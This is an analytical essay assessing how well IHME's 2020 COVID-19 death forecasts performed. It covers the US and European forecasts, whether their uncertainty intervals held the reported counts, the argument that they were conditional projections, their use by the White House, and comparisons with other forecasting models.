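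Forecast and reported daily deaths quickly diverged. The same bell curve gives about 1,300 deaths for 30 April, when the country was reporting about 2,000 a day, and about 30 for 26 May. International Business Times reported 1,535 deaths for 26 May and more than 700 for the day before, a jump probably explained by late reporting. IHME had expected daily deaths to fall below ten by 6 June at the latest, but even in the lowest week, at the end of June, there were more than 500 a day.

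Schroeder reports that 107,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of May. That is 32% more than IHME first forecast for the whole period to about the start of August, and 77% more than it forecast on 17 April.

The hybrid model that IHME introduced on 4 May described the slow decline better but didn't predict the summer wave. International Business Times reported that in late May IHME projected 1,059 deaths for 1 June and 81 for 4 August. The CDC's seven-day average of daily deaths on 1 August was 1,145, about 14 times the projection for 4 August.

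### Whether the intervals held the count

The reported count reached about 156,000 by 4 August. The table compares this count with the forecast in each release. The interval for 13 April comes from KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*.

| Release | Count on 4 August divided by central forecast | Upper limit of the 95% interval | Was the count inside? |
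|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 1.9 | 162,106 | Yes |
| 2 April | 1.7 | 177,866 | Yes |
| 5 April | 1.9 | 136,401 | No |
| 8 April | 2.6 | About 126,000 | No |
| 13 April | 2.3 | 175,965 | Yes |
| 17 April | 2.6 | 140,381 | No |
| 27 April | 2.1 | 130,666 | No |
| 29 April | 2.2 | 114,200 | No |
| 4 May | 1.2 | 242,890 | Yes |

The five misses don't depend on which count is used. The NCHS figures add up to about 115,000 deaths by 6 June, and each week from then until August had at least 3,808 more, so the total was at least 145,000 by 1 August. The March interval only just included the count, and only because its upper limit was twice its central forecast.

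This comparison is somewhat harsh because IHME wrote that it was forecasting only the first wave, and about 49,000 of the deaths came after May. Every interval from the March and April forecasts included the 107,000 deaths counted by the end of May. However, all eight central forecasts were too low. The forecasts also came from versions of the same model fitted to overlapping data, so their eight successes are much weaker evidence than successes in eight separate epidemics would be.

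The totals include people who had already died, so they also make the late April forecasts of future deaths look more accurate than they were. On 30 April, IHME's latest forecast was about 9,500 deaths above the count, but about 93,000 more people died by early August. The 4 May forecast was much closer. It implied about 66,000 deaths beyond the 68,762 already counted (World Economic Forum, 2020), and there were about 87,000.

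IHME's Theo Vos defended the changing forecasts by saying they were "well within the uncertainty bounds". This was often true, but only because the bounds were so wide. According to KQED, IHME's forecast of deaths in Massachusetts was 5,625 on 8 April and 8,219 on 13 April. On 17 April it was 3,236, with an uncertainty interval of 1,289 to 9,426, which includes all three forecasts. A Boston hospital could have planned for a wave that was nearly over or one that had barely started, and either plan would have been consistent with the model.

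### Next-day forecasts for the states

Next-day state forecasts can be checked against about fifty outcomes every day, while a forecast of the national total can be checked against only one, months later. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) used the state forecasts to test IHME's model without examining its assumptions. They checked whether the deaths Johns Hopkins counted in each state fell inside the 95% interval that IHME had forecast the day before.

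| Date of the deaths | Inside the interval | Count below the interval | Count above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 8 April | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| 13 April | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 April | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
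| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

From 30 March to 2 April, between 51% and 76% of states were outside their intervals, instead of the expected 5%. Newer forecasts were not reliably better than older ones. For 1 April, the intervals contained the actual counts for 43% of states when the forecasts were made three days ahead, 37% when made two days ahead and 24% when made one day ahead. In states where the count on 31 March was above the interval, the errors of the one-day and two-day forecasts were almost perfectly correlated, so the extra day of data had barely corrected them.

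Coverage rose above 80% for most of April, after IHME began basing its intervals on past errors. Marchant and colleagues tested whether the forecasts themselves had improved as well. They converted each state's error into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−|percentage error|))

The score is 0.5 for a perfect forecast and approaches 1 for a very large error, so a few extreme values cannot dominate the comparison. The next-day scores did not improve in April, and on 4 and 13 April they were significantly worse than before. The intervals had become much wider relative to each state's forecast peak. Marchant and colleagues concluded that this probably explained the better coverage, and questioned whether such wide intervals were useful for policy.

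The revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and they contained the actual death count in far fewer states. For 2 May, the new model's next-day intervals contained the count in 45% of states, compared with 88% for the old model's forecasts from four days earlier. By 4 May the new model's figure had fallen to 23%, and deaths were below the lower limit in 71% of states. IHME had underpredicted deaths for the second half of April and was now overpredicting them.

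The way states report deaths probably explains part of this failure. Many report fewer deaths over a weekend and catch up on Tuesday. Counts tended to be below the intervals on Monday 30 March and above them on Tuesday 31 March. The period from 2 to 4 May ran from a Saturday to a Monday. A smooth curve can't follow such swings, but it doesn't need to follow them to forecast the peak.

The test also has a problem in small states. If IHME expected 0.6 deaths in a state, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9, the actual count would always fall outside the interval because it has to be a whole number. IHME's March intervals covered uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of daily counts around it. The test therefore shows that the intervals did not work as ranges for the next day's deaths, which is how most readers would have understood them, but it is weaker evidence about the curve itself.

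Accurate next-day forecasts are also weak evidence of an accurate forecast of total deaths. Marchant and colleagues found that the model's next-day forecasts were consistently accurate for New York and much less so for neighboring New Jersey. Yet IHME's forecast of New York's total deaths more than doubled in three weeks, from 10,243 on 27 March to 21,812 on 17 April.

### The case for reading it as a conditional projection

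The main defense of IHME is that its forecast of about 60,000 deaths was a conditional projection. Schroeder, a philosopher, argued that it assumed the whole country would keep strict distancing in place through May. Much of the country never did, so on this reading the 107,000 deaths by the end of May do not show that the projection was wrong.

Schroeder compared the model to an economic projection whose title included the assumption that Trump would win re-election. Once polls indicated that he would probably lose, no one would read the projection as a prediction of what the economy would do, whatever its makers had intended.

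The heading on IHME's website and its March paper are good evidence for this reading. In the paper, IHME estimated how many people would die "assuming social distancing measures are maintained" and warned that deaths could be substantially higher if states did not enforce distancing.

On 3 April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the model assumed a stay-at-home order in every state until summer, and that Alabama and Missouri had not yet issued one.

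But IHME's researchers described the model as a forecast. Murray answered critics by saying "We were willing to make a forecast", and cited results that had proved accurate. IHME's April paper says that hospital planners need "forecasts of the most likely trajectory" and that none had been available for the states until then. IHME's Ali Mokdad told CNN on 20 April that the country had passed its peak and that "our models have been following the deaths accurately" (The Washington Times, 2020). Mokdad treated the match with deaths as evidence for the model, so a mismatch must count as evidence against it.

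IHME offered the forecast to both government policymakers and hospital administrators, but Schroeder argued that the two groups need different things. Hospitals need a forecast, while a governor deciding whether to close businesses needs to know what would happen with and without closures. A forecast doesn't provide that comparison, because it already includes a guess about what the governor will do. IHME's model projected what would happen with strict distancing but not without it.

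Schroeder thought IHME was too experienced to have believed that the United States would respond as strictly as New Zealand, and inferred that it had built the model around a condition it considered unlikely. But Schroeder also reports that Murray expressed surprise that most states had not adopted the measures the model assumed, which suggests that IHME had expected them to. Most likely, IHME meant the figures as a forecast, believed the condition would hold, and stated it openly. Schroeder's argument does not depend on what IHME intended, though, because it is about how best to read the model.

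Schroeder disclosed being a visiting fellow at IHME for several months in 2010 and later writing and editing work with Murray, but reported no contact with anyone at IHME since the pandemic began. The argument is based on published documents, so readers can judge it without relying on Schroeder's independence.

### Testing the defense

The defense that the forecasts assumed distancing through May can be tested wherever distancing stayed in place that long, or wherever the assumption could not have affected the result. Next-day forecasts are the simplest case. People who died on 31 March had caught the virus weeks earlier, so nothing that states did afterwards could have changed the count. A failure to keep distancing in place through May therefore cannot explain the errors that Marchant and colleagues found in these forecasts.

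The timing of deaths in April is a more serious problem for the defense. On 8 April, IHME projected 60,415 deaths by early August, assuming that the remaining states would close within seven days. The count had passed that figure by 30 April. IHME estimated that deaths peaked about three weeks after closures, so closures on 15 April could have prevented few deaths before May. Early reopening can't explain the excess either. Quartz reported that some governors planned to relax distancing from 24 April, too late to have much effect on deaths that month. The projection would therefore almost certainly have been too low even if every state had met the condition.

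IHME treated three measures as enough for full distancing in its formula, and its April paper assumed only that states would close schools and non-essential businesses and issue stay-at-home orders. Few states restricted travel as severely as Wuhan did. If full distancing required that, hardly any state would have met the condition, and there would be almost nothing to test the projection against.

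This also undermines Schroeder's estimate that, if the model was accurate, the failure to enact strict distancing led to about 47,000 deaths by the end of May. That figure is the difference between the 107,000 actual deaths and the 60,000 the model forecast. Since the forecast was too low, the difference overstates how many deaths strict distancing could have prevented, at least if it began in April. Schroeder pointed out that Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had only 9,000 deaths in its first wave. This suggests that an earlier response could have saved many American lives, but measures introduced in April could not have prevented infections in March.

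The forecast can also be tested in states that stayed closed, as it assumed they would. New York had not lifted any of its measures by early May, according to *Trump Falsely Claims COVID-19 Death Projection Assumes ‘No Mitigation’*, an article by FactCheck.org. IHME's central forecast of 27 March was 10,243 deaths in the whole state by early August. New York City alone had counted just over 10,000 by 14 April, including probable deaths. The state's 95% interval was wide, at 5,167 to 26,444, but the central forecast was far too low.

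New Jersey kept its stay-at-home order into June. On 17 April, IHME forecast 6,952 deaths there, with an interval of 4,160 to 14,367. *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up*, which IHME published in May, raised the forecast to 14,752, above the old upper limit. The lower end of the new interval, 12,255, was 76% higher than the April forecast. The May figures are revised forecasts, not final counts, but IHME would probably not have doubled its forecast for a state still under a stay-at-home order if deaths had been following the April curve. Spain and Italy, which were under national lockdowns, allow a similar test with whole countries.

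The defense is much more convincing for Arizona. Lohr (2020) compared IHME's 13 April forecast with deaths in the state up to 3 August in *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April*. IHME had expected daily deaths to start falling in early May, but they were still rising at the end of July, and total deaths by then were above the forecast's 95% interval. Arizona let restaurants and other businesses reopen on 11 May, almost three weeks earlier than the model assumed, and tests were hard to get in May and June.

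This error probably came from the early reopening and the assumption that Arizona would follow the course of places hit before it. Lohr did not blame the symmetric curve. Arizona had not reached its peak, so the shape of the decline had not yet mattered. Lohr noted that the forecast might have been poor even with the right assumptions about distancing. Still, deaths in July depended on what people did in May and June, so they did not refute the April figure as a conditional projection.

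The defense therefore explains much of the error in states that reopened early and in the summer count, but not why deaths had passed 60,000 by the end of April or why they fell so slowly in states that stayed closed.

### How the White House used the numbers

The White House first used the forecast to argue for more distancing. On 24 March, President Trump said he wanted the country open by Easter, 12 April. At a briefing five days later, he extended the national guidelines to 30 April. The transcript (White House, 2020) shows that the forecast was only one of several influences. Deborah Birx said that her team had reviewed 12 models and then built its own estimate from reported cases. She said IHME had been working in parallel and had "ended up at the same numbers".

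The White House and IHME forecasts were only roughly similar. Trump spoke of 100,000 to 200,000 deaths with distancing in place, and two days later the White House projected 100,000 to 240,000, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Trump* (2020). IHME's central forecast was 81,114, below both ranges. KQED's article later attributed the 240,000 figure to IHME, but IHME's upper limit in March was 162,106.

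Projections of deaths without distancing probably mattered more to the decision. Birx said that models predicted 1.6 to 2.2 million deaths without any distancing, and Trump repeated the 2.2 million figure several times. IHME's model had no scenario without distancing, so it could not be used to compare deaths with and without it.

Trump also told reporters that deaths would probably peak in two weeks, around Easter, and should then come down, "hopefully very substantially". He expected the country to be well on its way to recovery by 1 June. Like IHME, he was right about the peak but too optimistic about the decline.

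In April, the lower forecasts began to support reopening. Hot Air's *How overly optimistic modeling distorted Trump team’s coronavirus response* (2020) reposted a Politico report that the sudden drop in IHME's numbers had given the administration, governors and some health professionals the confidence to suggest reopening by summer. Quartz reported that the administration seemed to be using the model as one of its main guides to when distancing could end. That date depended on how fast deaths would fall, which was the part of the forecast with the least evidence behind it.

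The difference between a forecast and a conditional projection mattered most for the projection of 60,000 deaths, which assumed that distancing would continue through May and so could not show that ending it sooner was safe. Schroeder considered even the March extension of distancing a misuse of the model, because the White House cited the model to support measures much shorter and weaker than it assumed. That criticism seems too strict for March, when the forecast helped justify a longer period of distancing than Trump had wanted, but it is fair for the way officials used the April figures.

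In KQED's article, Ruth Etzioni, the disease modeler in Seattle, also warned that people would give the government's response too much credit if they believed that the early forecasts had been sound and that distancing had then brought the numbers down. They might then conclude that measures much weaker than Wuhan's were enough.

The forecast rose to 134,475 deaths in May. Asked on 5 May whether the increase was due to states relaxing restrictions too early, Trump rejected the figure, saying that it "assumes no mitigation". FactCheck.org found that this was wrong. The new model assumed that states would keep their existing measures unless they had already lifted them or announced an end date, and an IHME spokesperson said that the model had "always assumed mitigation". By 5 May, the Johns Hopkins count of US deaths was already above 70,000, the upper end of the range Trump had given eight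 days earlier.

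## Why the same method did well in one country and badly in another

On 7 April 2020, IHME published forecasts for 29 European countries, using the same symmetric curve and eight reference places (Wuhan and seven regions of Italy and Spain) as its US release two days earlier. Because the method and date were the same for every country, these forecasts are a better test of forecasting from other places' epidemics than the single US total.

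### Forecast and reported deaths

IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts for Europe* (2020) predicted a total of 151,680 deaths by 4 August. The national counts for that date in the World Health Organization's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) add up to 182,703, or 20% more. The predicted total looks fairly accurate only because the UK forecast was much too high. For the other 28 countries, IHME forecast 85,366 deaths and the count was 136,493, or 60% more.

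| Country | Forecast | Interval | Reported by 4 August | Reported divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8,802 | 2,255–23,727 | 9,156 | 1.0 |
| Netherlands | 5,808 | 2,358–19,173 | 6,140 | 1.1 |
| Sweden | 4,182 | 801–4,724 | 5,744 | 1.4 |
| Spain | 19,209 | 14,605–30,616 | 28,472 | 1.5 |
| Italy | 20,300 | 18,531–22,824 | 35,166 | 1.7 |
| France | 15,058 | 9,401–27,727 | 30,175 | 2.0 |
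| Belgium | 3,546 | 2,024–6,232 | 9,850 | 2.8 |
| Portugal | 471 | 348–765 | 1,738 | 3.7 |
| Ireland | 401 | 208–626 | 1,763 | 4.4 |
| United Kingdom | 66,314 | 14,573–219,211 | 46,210 | 0.7 |
| Norway | 669 | 164–1,104 | 256 | 0.4 |

IHME first uploaded the wrong intervals, so the ones given here come from its *Correction in Uncertainty Intervals for Cumulative COVID-19 Death Forecasts in Europe* (2020). The first range for the UK was 55,022 to 79,995. Sylvia Richardson, a statistician at Cambridge, called it "both extreme and too precise" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME)*. The corrected range is so wide that almost any plausible outcome would have fallen inside it.

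The count was inside the interval in 23 of the 29 countries, or 79%. In the other six (Belgium, France, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Sweden) it was above the upper limit.

IHME forecast more than 1,000 deaths in each of nine countries, and the count was higher than the forecast in all of them except the UK and Poland. Half of the other 20 forecasts were too high and half were too low, and some were far off. IHME forecast 251 deaths in Slovakia, for example, and there were 29.

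The median error across all 29 countries was a factor of 1.7. Two forecasts, those for Germany and the Netherlands, were within 6% of the count, which is about as many as would be expected by chance with errors that large. The accuracy of the German forecast is therefore weak evidence that the method suited Germany.

### Why the German total was so close

The daily figures are a better test than the total. IHME's predicted peak dates for Germany, Sweden and the UK were all too late.

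| Country | Forecast peak in deaths | Actual peak by date of death |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 377 on 19 April | About 244 a day, 6–12 April |
| Sweden | 134 on 24 April | About 120 a day above normal, 6–12 April |
| United Kingdom | 2,932 on 17 April | 1,441 on 8 April |

Germany's federal statistical office, Destatis, reported 1,708 COVID-19 deaths in the peak week, followed by 1,553, 1,131 and 752 in the next three weeks (*Press release No. 194 of 29 May 2020*, 2020). Around 19 April, about 190 people a day were dying, half as many as IHME had forecast.

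The forecast was far too high in mid-April but ended close to the right total, so it must have been too low later, and the two errors cancelled out. A bell curve with IHME's peak and total would have only about 500 deaths after 3 May, but roughly 2,000 people died after that date. IHME added up separate curves for the German states, so its national curve was probably somewhat wider than a single bell, but it still peaked too high and declined too fast.

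IHME's next forecast for Germany supports this explanation. By mid-April, the data showed a lower peak, and IHME cut its forecast of total German deaths to 4,957 in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*. IHME had recorded 3,570 German deaths by then and expected only about 1,400 more, but about 5,600 more people died by August. With the peak corrected, the forecast was 46% too low. The Swedish forecast improved over the same ten days, rising from 4,182 to 5,890, within 3% of the final count.

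Reporting delays account for some of the error in the peak dates. IHME's mid-April count of 3,570 German deaths was lower than the 3,647 that Destatis lists for the three weeks to 12 April alone, so the data were several days behind. But the forecast peaks were nine days to more than two weeks late, which is probably too much for reporting delays alone to explain.

### How far along each epidemic was

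Italy's total deaths were far above the narrow interval that IHME's model forecast, even though Italy had more data on deaths than the UK. The Conversation's *Coronavirus* had suggested at the time that the model might be "very accurate" for Italy because of its longer record.

IHME's press release described the UK, Germany, Norway and Greece as still early in their epidemics. The forecasts for the UK, Norway and Greece were much too high, and the German forecast was nearly right. The press release described the Netherlands, Ireland, Austria and Luxembourg as near their peaks, and Italy, Spain, France and Portugal as at or past theirs. The forecasts for all eight were too low, although the Dutch one was only slightly so.

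The two errors in the German forecast can explain this pattern. A forecast made before the peak can be wrong about both the height of the peak and the speed of the decline. Predicting too high a peak can offset, or even outweigh, the effect of predicting too fast a decline. After the peak, the height is known, so only the error in the decline remains.

The difference is clearer after subtracting the deaths that had already occurred. *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Deaths 2020-04-04 (2020)*, from a series by Oxford forecasters, lists the deaths counted by 4 April.

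| Country | Counted by 4 April | Further deaths forecast | Further deaths reported | Reported divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 15,362 | 4,938 | 19,804 | 4.0 |
| Spain | 11,947 | 7,262 | 16,525 | 2.3 |
| France | 7,560 | 7,498 | 22,615 | 3.0 |
| Portugal | 266 | 205 | 1,472 | 7.2 |
| Germany | 1,444 | 7,358 | 7,712 | 1.0 |
| Sweden | 373 | 3,809 | 5,371 | 1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 4,313 | 62,001 | 41,897 | 0.7 |

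Italy's total deaths were only 1.7 times the forecast, but its deaths after 4 April were four times the forecast for that period. A longer record made the forecast total look more accurate because it included more deaths that had already happened.

IHME also probably mistook a pause in the growth of Portugal's epidemic for its peak. It believed that deaths there had peaked on 3 April, at 37 a day, and that the shortage of intensive-care beds had peaked the same day. Its mid-April paper moved Portugal's peak in hospital use to 16 April and doubled the forecast total to 980 deaths.

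In the UK, the main error was in the height of the peak. The British count rose by 83% between 1 and 4 April, and at that pace a few extra days of growth can double the forecast peak. *At least 1,000 Covid-19 deaths per day for most of April* (Mellor, 2020) gives the actual peak as 1,441 deaths, based on death certificates, about half of IHME's forecast. According to The London Economic, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London had said IHME's figures were twice as high as they should be. He was right about the peak, but the forecast total was only 44% too high.

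IHME soon revised its British forecast to 37,494 total deaths, with a peak of 1,674 still on about 17 April, according to Gulf Times' *US institute revises down forecast for UK*. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported another revision, to 23,791, while the mid-April paper gave 37,521. In Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the updated IHME model*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter said the method seemed "too sensitive to small changes in data and assumptions" to be reliable for the UK.

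In the same comments, the infectious-disease specialist Babak Javid noted that IHME had raised its estimate of available British intensive-care beds from about 800 to 6,800, and suggested that the model's predictions depended heavily on such assumptions. The higher estimate affected the forecast shortage of beds but cannot explain the lower death toll, because IHME calculated the need for beds from deaths, not the other way round.

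### Slow declines under lockdown

Italy and Spain were under national lockdowns, so a lack of the closures that IHME assumed cannot explain why its forecasts for them failed. IHME put Italy's peak in intensive-care use on 28 March. A week later, Italy had recorded only 44% of the deaths it would report by August. If deaths had fallen as fast as they rose, that share would probably have been well over half.

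The mid-April paper raised the Italian forecast to 26,007, with an interval of 23,589 to 31,056. The whole interval was above the one from ten days earlier, although the lockdown was still in force. The final count was above both intervals.

Deaths also fell slowly in the UK. According to Guernsey Press (2021), daily deaths were down 89% two months after the 8 April peak, and a UK-wide lockdown had played a crucial role in the decline. A bell curve with IHME's forecast peak and total would have fallen 89% in 19 days.

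A lockdown can stop infections from growing and still produce a slow decline. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others before the lockdown, so infections multiply by 2.5 with each generation of cases. For infections to fall as fast as they rose, each person could infect only 0.4 others (1 divided by 2.5). A weaker lockdown that reduces the number to 0.8 also makes infections peak, but they then fall by only 20% per generation.

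If a generation takes five days, an 89% fall takes about 12 days when each infected person infects 0.4 others on average, and about 49 days when each infects 0.8. Britain's decline corresponds to roughly 0.8. IHME's symmetric curve could therefore be right only if closures did much more than stop the epidemic from growing. Wuhan's lockdown may have come close to reducing transmission that much, but the European lockdowns did not.

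### Closures and compliance

IHME assumed that any country without full closures would impose them within a week, but Sweden did not. Medical Xpress' *Coronavirus deaths in Sweden pass 1,000* (2020) reported on 14 April that the country had still not imposed the lockdown orders used elsewhere.

Sweden's count was 1.4 times the forecast, a smaller error than in Italy, Spain or France. If missing closures were the main cause of error, the Swedish forecast should have been among the worst. Sweden's peak also came earlier than forecast. Statistics Sweden's *Highest mortality this millennium noted in Sweden* gives 8 April as the day with the most deaths from all causes, 16 days before IHME's forecast peak in COVID-19 deaths. Swedes had probably reduced their contacts without being ordered to, and the formula counted only official orders.

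Norway's experience suggests that stricter policies may still have mattered. It had closed its schools and many businesses in March. IHME's forecasts implied about three times as many deaths per head in Sweden as in Norway, but the actual ratio was more than ten to one. The forecast was too low for Sweden, which had looser rules, and too high for Norway, as one would expect if the model underestimated the effect of distancing. Comparing two countries is not enough to confirm this, though, because they also differed in how widely the virus had spread before anyone acted.

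Countries also differed in policies other than closures. Richardson, in the second set of Science Media Centre comments, attributed Germany's better course to testing on a massive scale and isolating infected people. IHME's distancing covariate did not include testing, which may be one reason the German peak was lower than forecast.

### Regional epidemics

A national curve can also decline slowly because its regions peak at different times. Statistics Sweden's *No discernible increase in the number of deaths* records that deaths from all causes in Stockholm County fell 15%, from 774 in the week ending 12 April to 659 the next week. In the rest of the country they rose from 1,765 to 1,783. The national total therefore fell by only 4%, even though the epidemic in the capital was already receding. These counts were preliminary, and the agency expected to revise them upwards.

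Differences in regional timing explain less in the UK. Oke and Heneghan's *COVID-19 Death Data in England* (2020) found that hospital deaths peaked on 4 April in London and on 8 April in the rest of England. Guernsey Press gives 9 April as the deadliest day of Scotland's first wave. Gaps of four or five days widen the national peak a little but cannot produce a decline lasting two months.

Differences in timing between regions also don't fully explain the errors in Italy and Spain, because IHME forecast their regions separately. For example, it expected deaths to peak on 7 April in Calabria and on 16 April in Puglia, after the peak in the north. Adding up the regional curves allowed for these differences, but the national totals were still too low because the forecast decline in each region was too fast.

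### Changes in what counted as a COVID-19 death

France's death count almost doubled in three days, from 4,032 on 1 April to 7,560 on 4 April. *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Deaths 2020-04-01 (2020)* had extrapolated the earlier trend to 5,440, about 2,100 too low. France had begun to include deaths in care homes, which probably explains most of the difference.

A batch of older deaths reported all at once can look like a sharp peak followed by a decline. Three days after the jump, IHME said France was just passing its peak. The new definition may have contributed to that judgement, but it cannot explain the whole error. The mid-April forecast started from a count of 18,485, which already included the care-home deaths, and the final count was still a third higher than the forecast.

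The UK twice changed its definition of which deaths to count. *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Confirmed 2020-04-29 (2020)* notes that the UK revised its count at the end of April to include deaths in care homes, and warns against comparing earlier forecasts with the new series. IHME had fitted its forecast to the narrower count, so comparing it with the new series makes its overestimate look smaller than it was.

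Until August, England counted anyone who died after testing positive, whatever the cause. The UK then stopped counting people who died more than 28 days after a positive test. The BBC's *Coronavirus* reported that this change reduced the British total from 46,706 to 41,329. IHME's forecast was 44% above the WHO figure for 4 August and 60% above the revised total.

The new rule also left out some people who had died of COVID-19. Public Health England's *Behind the headlines* (2020) reported that 54% of the 4,219 deaths excluded by a 28-day limit had COVID-19 on the death certificate.

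Counting deaths from all causes avoids these problems. Medical Xpress (2020) reported more than 22,000 deaths in England and Wales in one week of mid-April, compared with 9,000 to 11,000 in the same week of earlier years. Even if COVID-19 caused all the extra deaths, it killed roughly 1,700 people a day, far fewer than the 2,932 that IHME forecast for the whole UK. In Germany, Destatis counted 7,486 more deaths than usual over six weeks, close to the 7,083 confirmed COVID-19 deaths. Undercounting is therefore unlikely to explain why the German total matched the forecast.

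### The objections of Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell

Jewell and colleagues had predicted several of these problems in their April critique. They doubted that distancing would work equally well everywhere. They also pointed out that very few places had a complete curve yet, and that the first ones to have one might be a poor guide to the rest.

This selection effect is especially strong for the decline. In early April, a place could provide a complete curve only if its epidemic had ended within about three months, so the complete curves excluded places where deaths would take much longer to fall. Of IHME's eight reference locations on 7 April, only Wuhan had brought new cases close to zero. The other seven had passed their peaks, but their declines had barely begun.

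The European results support the objection about the decline but not about the date of the peak. If the reference places had peaked unusually early, the forecast peaks for other countries should have been too early, but those for Germany, Sweden and the UK were too late. People changing their behavior before official orders, as probably happened in Sweden, could have outweighed the selection effect.

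Jewell and colleagues also questioned the death counts. They wrote that Italy reported only hospital deaths, and that unexplained extra deaths in Bergamo were several times the official COVID-19 toll. They acknowledged that undercounting might leave the shape of the curve unchanged, but only if the share of deaths missed stayed the same over time and between places. The jump in the French count shows how quickly that share could change.

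They also warned that readers were wrongly treating the upper limits of IHME's intervals as worst cases. The model implied that less than 5% of the population would be infected, and a larger epidemic could cause more deaths than the upper limit. Six European countries had passed their upper limits by August.

### Whether more reference regions helped

IHME responded that the evidence was improving as more places peaked. In its 5 April release, it said that seven more locations had strengthened its estimates of when each state would peak. Later that month, Theo Vos told reporters, in an article KQED republished, that IHME was "becoming more confident that the shape of the curve" was well informed by places outside the United States.

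The claim about peak dates is reasonable, since eight places provide more evidence than one. The claim about the shape is much weaker, because the added regions had peaked too recently to provide much information about the decline. Adding more regions at the same stage could not fix this, so IHME needed to follow the declines for longer.

The forecasts in the mid-April paper can be used to test whether the extra places helped. The table compares the 28 countries that appear in both releases.

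| | 7 April | Mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Reference places past their peak | 8 | 13 |
| Countries with more deaths than forecast | 17 | 22 |
| Countries with a count outside the interval | 6 | 12 |

The forecasts improved for Italy, Spain, France and the UK, but worsened for Germany, Poland and several smaller countries. The intervals were often too narrow. Bulgaria's, for example, was 38 to 86 deaths, but the count reached 388.

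This does not isolate the effect of the extra reference places, because IHME had also changed the model to allow flatter peaks and had ten more days of data from every country. Some epidemics also continued or resumed in the summer. Romania, for example, reported 19 new deaths on 4 August, so its death count was a poor measure of how fast a first wave declines.

France is a fairer comparison, because most of its deaths came in the spring. The early April forecast implied about 7,500 more deaths, and three times as many followed. The mid-April forecast implied about 4,100 more, and 2.9 times as many followed. The forecast total became more accurate, but the forecast of deaths still to come hardly improved.

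## How other forecasting methods did at the same task

In late March 2020, IHME predicted the date of the US peak in deaths to within about five days. Researchers can compare that result with only a handful of other models, because few of the hundreds of groups that forecast the pandemic kept public copies of their old forecasts.

### Errors in the date of the peak

Friedman, Liu and colleagues screened 386 models for *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (2021). Only seven covered at least five countries, forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead and had downloadable, dated records of past forecasts. The researchers belonged to IHME's forecasting team, whose model was one of the seven. Others can check the results using the published data and code, but the researchers chose the criteria and error measures.

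They smoothed each place's daily deaths and took the high points of the smoothed series as the peaks. They then scored the forecasts that each group had released after deaths began to rise and at least a week before the peak. The median error was 8 days for forecasts made one week ahead, 20 days at six weeks and 29 days at eight weeks. At six weeks, the models' median errors ranged from 15 days for the University of Southern California's to 34 days for the one from the University of California, Los Angeles.

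The forecast peaks were usually too early, by a median of 8 days for a place's first peak and 7 days for later ones. Experience of earlier waves helped only a little. The median error in either direction was 19 days for first peaks and 16 days for later ones.

A comparison with two rules that use no data shows that these errors are large. One rule is to always forecast that deaths are peaking today, and the other is to always forecast that they will peak in 30 days.

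| Time before the peak | Median error of the models | Error of "today" | Error of "in 30 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (7–13 days) | 8 days | About 10 days | About 20 days |
| Six weeks (42–48 days) | 20 days | About 45 days | About 15 days |
| Eight weeks (56–62 days) | 29 days | About 59 days | About 29 days |

The models did better than the 30-day rule close to the peak, but no better six to eight weeks ahead. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because 30 days is a convenient number chosen with hindsight. The test also favors the rule because Friedman and colleagues scored only places where deaths had already peaked. If deaths rise for half a year, a forecaster who keeps predicting a peak in 30 days is wrong for months, but most of those errors fall outside the eight weeks the table covers. The test therefore barely measures the risk of forecasting a peak that does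 not come.

The published study treated all of IHME's models as one, but a 2020 preprint had scored the curve-fitting model separately. Eight weeks ahead, that model's median error in predicting the date of the peak was 24 days, the lowest of any model, compared with 48 days for the Los Alamos National Laboratory model and 30 days across all models.

This is weaker support for curve-fitting than it seems. IHME used curve-fitting alone only until 29 April, so the curve-fitting forecasts it made eight weeks before a peak can only be for places that peaked between about 20 May and the end of June. Italy, Spain and New York had peaked long before then. The other models' scores came partly from different places and months.

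By these standards, IHME's forecast of the national peak was unusually good. It was made two weeks ahead, and its error was smaller than the median error of forecasts made one week ahead. But this is one success, and a model that is typically off by two or three weeks will sometimes be right by chance.

### Ten state peaks in 2020

A hospital also needs to know how high the peak will be. In *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models*, Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan (2023) tested forecasts of both the date and the height of the peak in US states. They used ten waves from spring and summer 2020 in which average daily deaths rose from less than half of their peak, peaked above 50, and then fell below half of the peak again.

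One comparison covered four models, from IHME, Los Alamos, the University of Texas at Austin, and Youyang Gu, who used machine learning to tune an SEIR model. Gu's model predicted the timing of the peaks most accurately, with an error of about 15 days or less when forecasting three to six weeks ahead. Forecasts of the peak's height made that far ahead were generally wrong by around 50%, but the error fell to between 20% and 25% as the peak approached.

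IHME's model often predicted the date or height of the peak accurately well in advance, but later releases were less accurate, so a hospital that followed every release could not have known which one to trust.

Dautel and colleagues also used forecasts from the 40 days before the peak and the two weeks after it to check whether each model correctly indicated if the peak had passed.

| | IHME | Gu | Los Alamos | Texas |
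|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in deaths over the next four weeks | 42% | 33% | 38% | 65% |
| Before the peak: forecasts that correctly put it in the future | 81% | 66% | 38% | 52% |
| After the peak: forecasts that correctly put it in the past | 79% | 90% | 100% | 91% |

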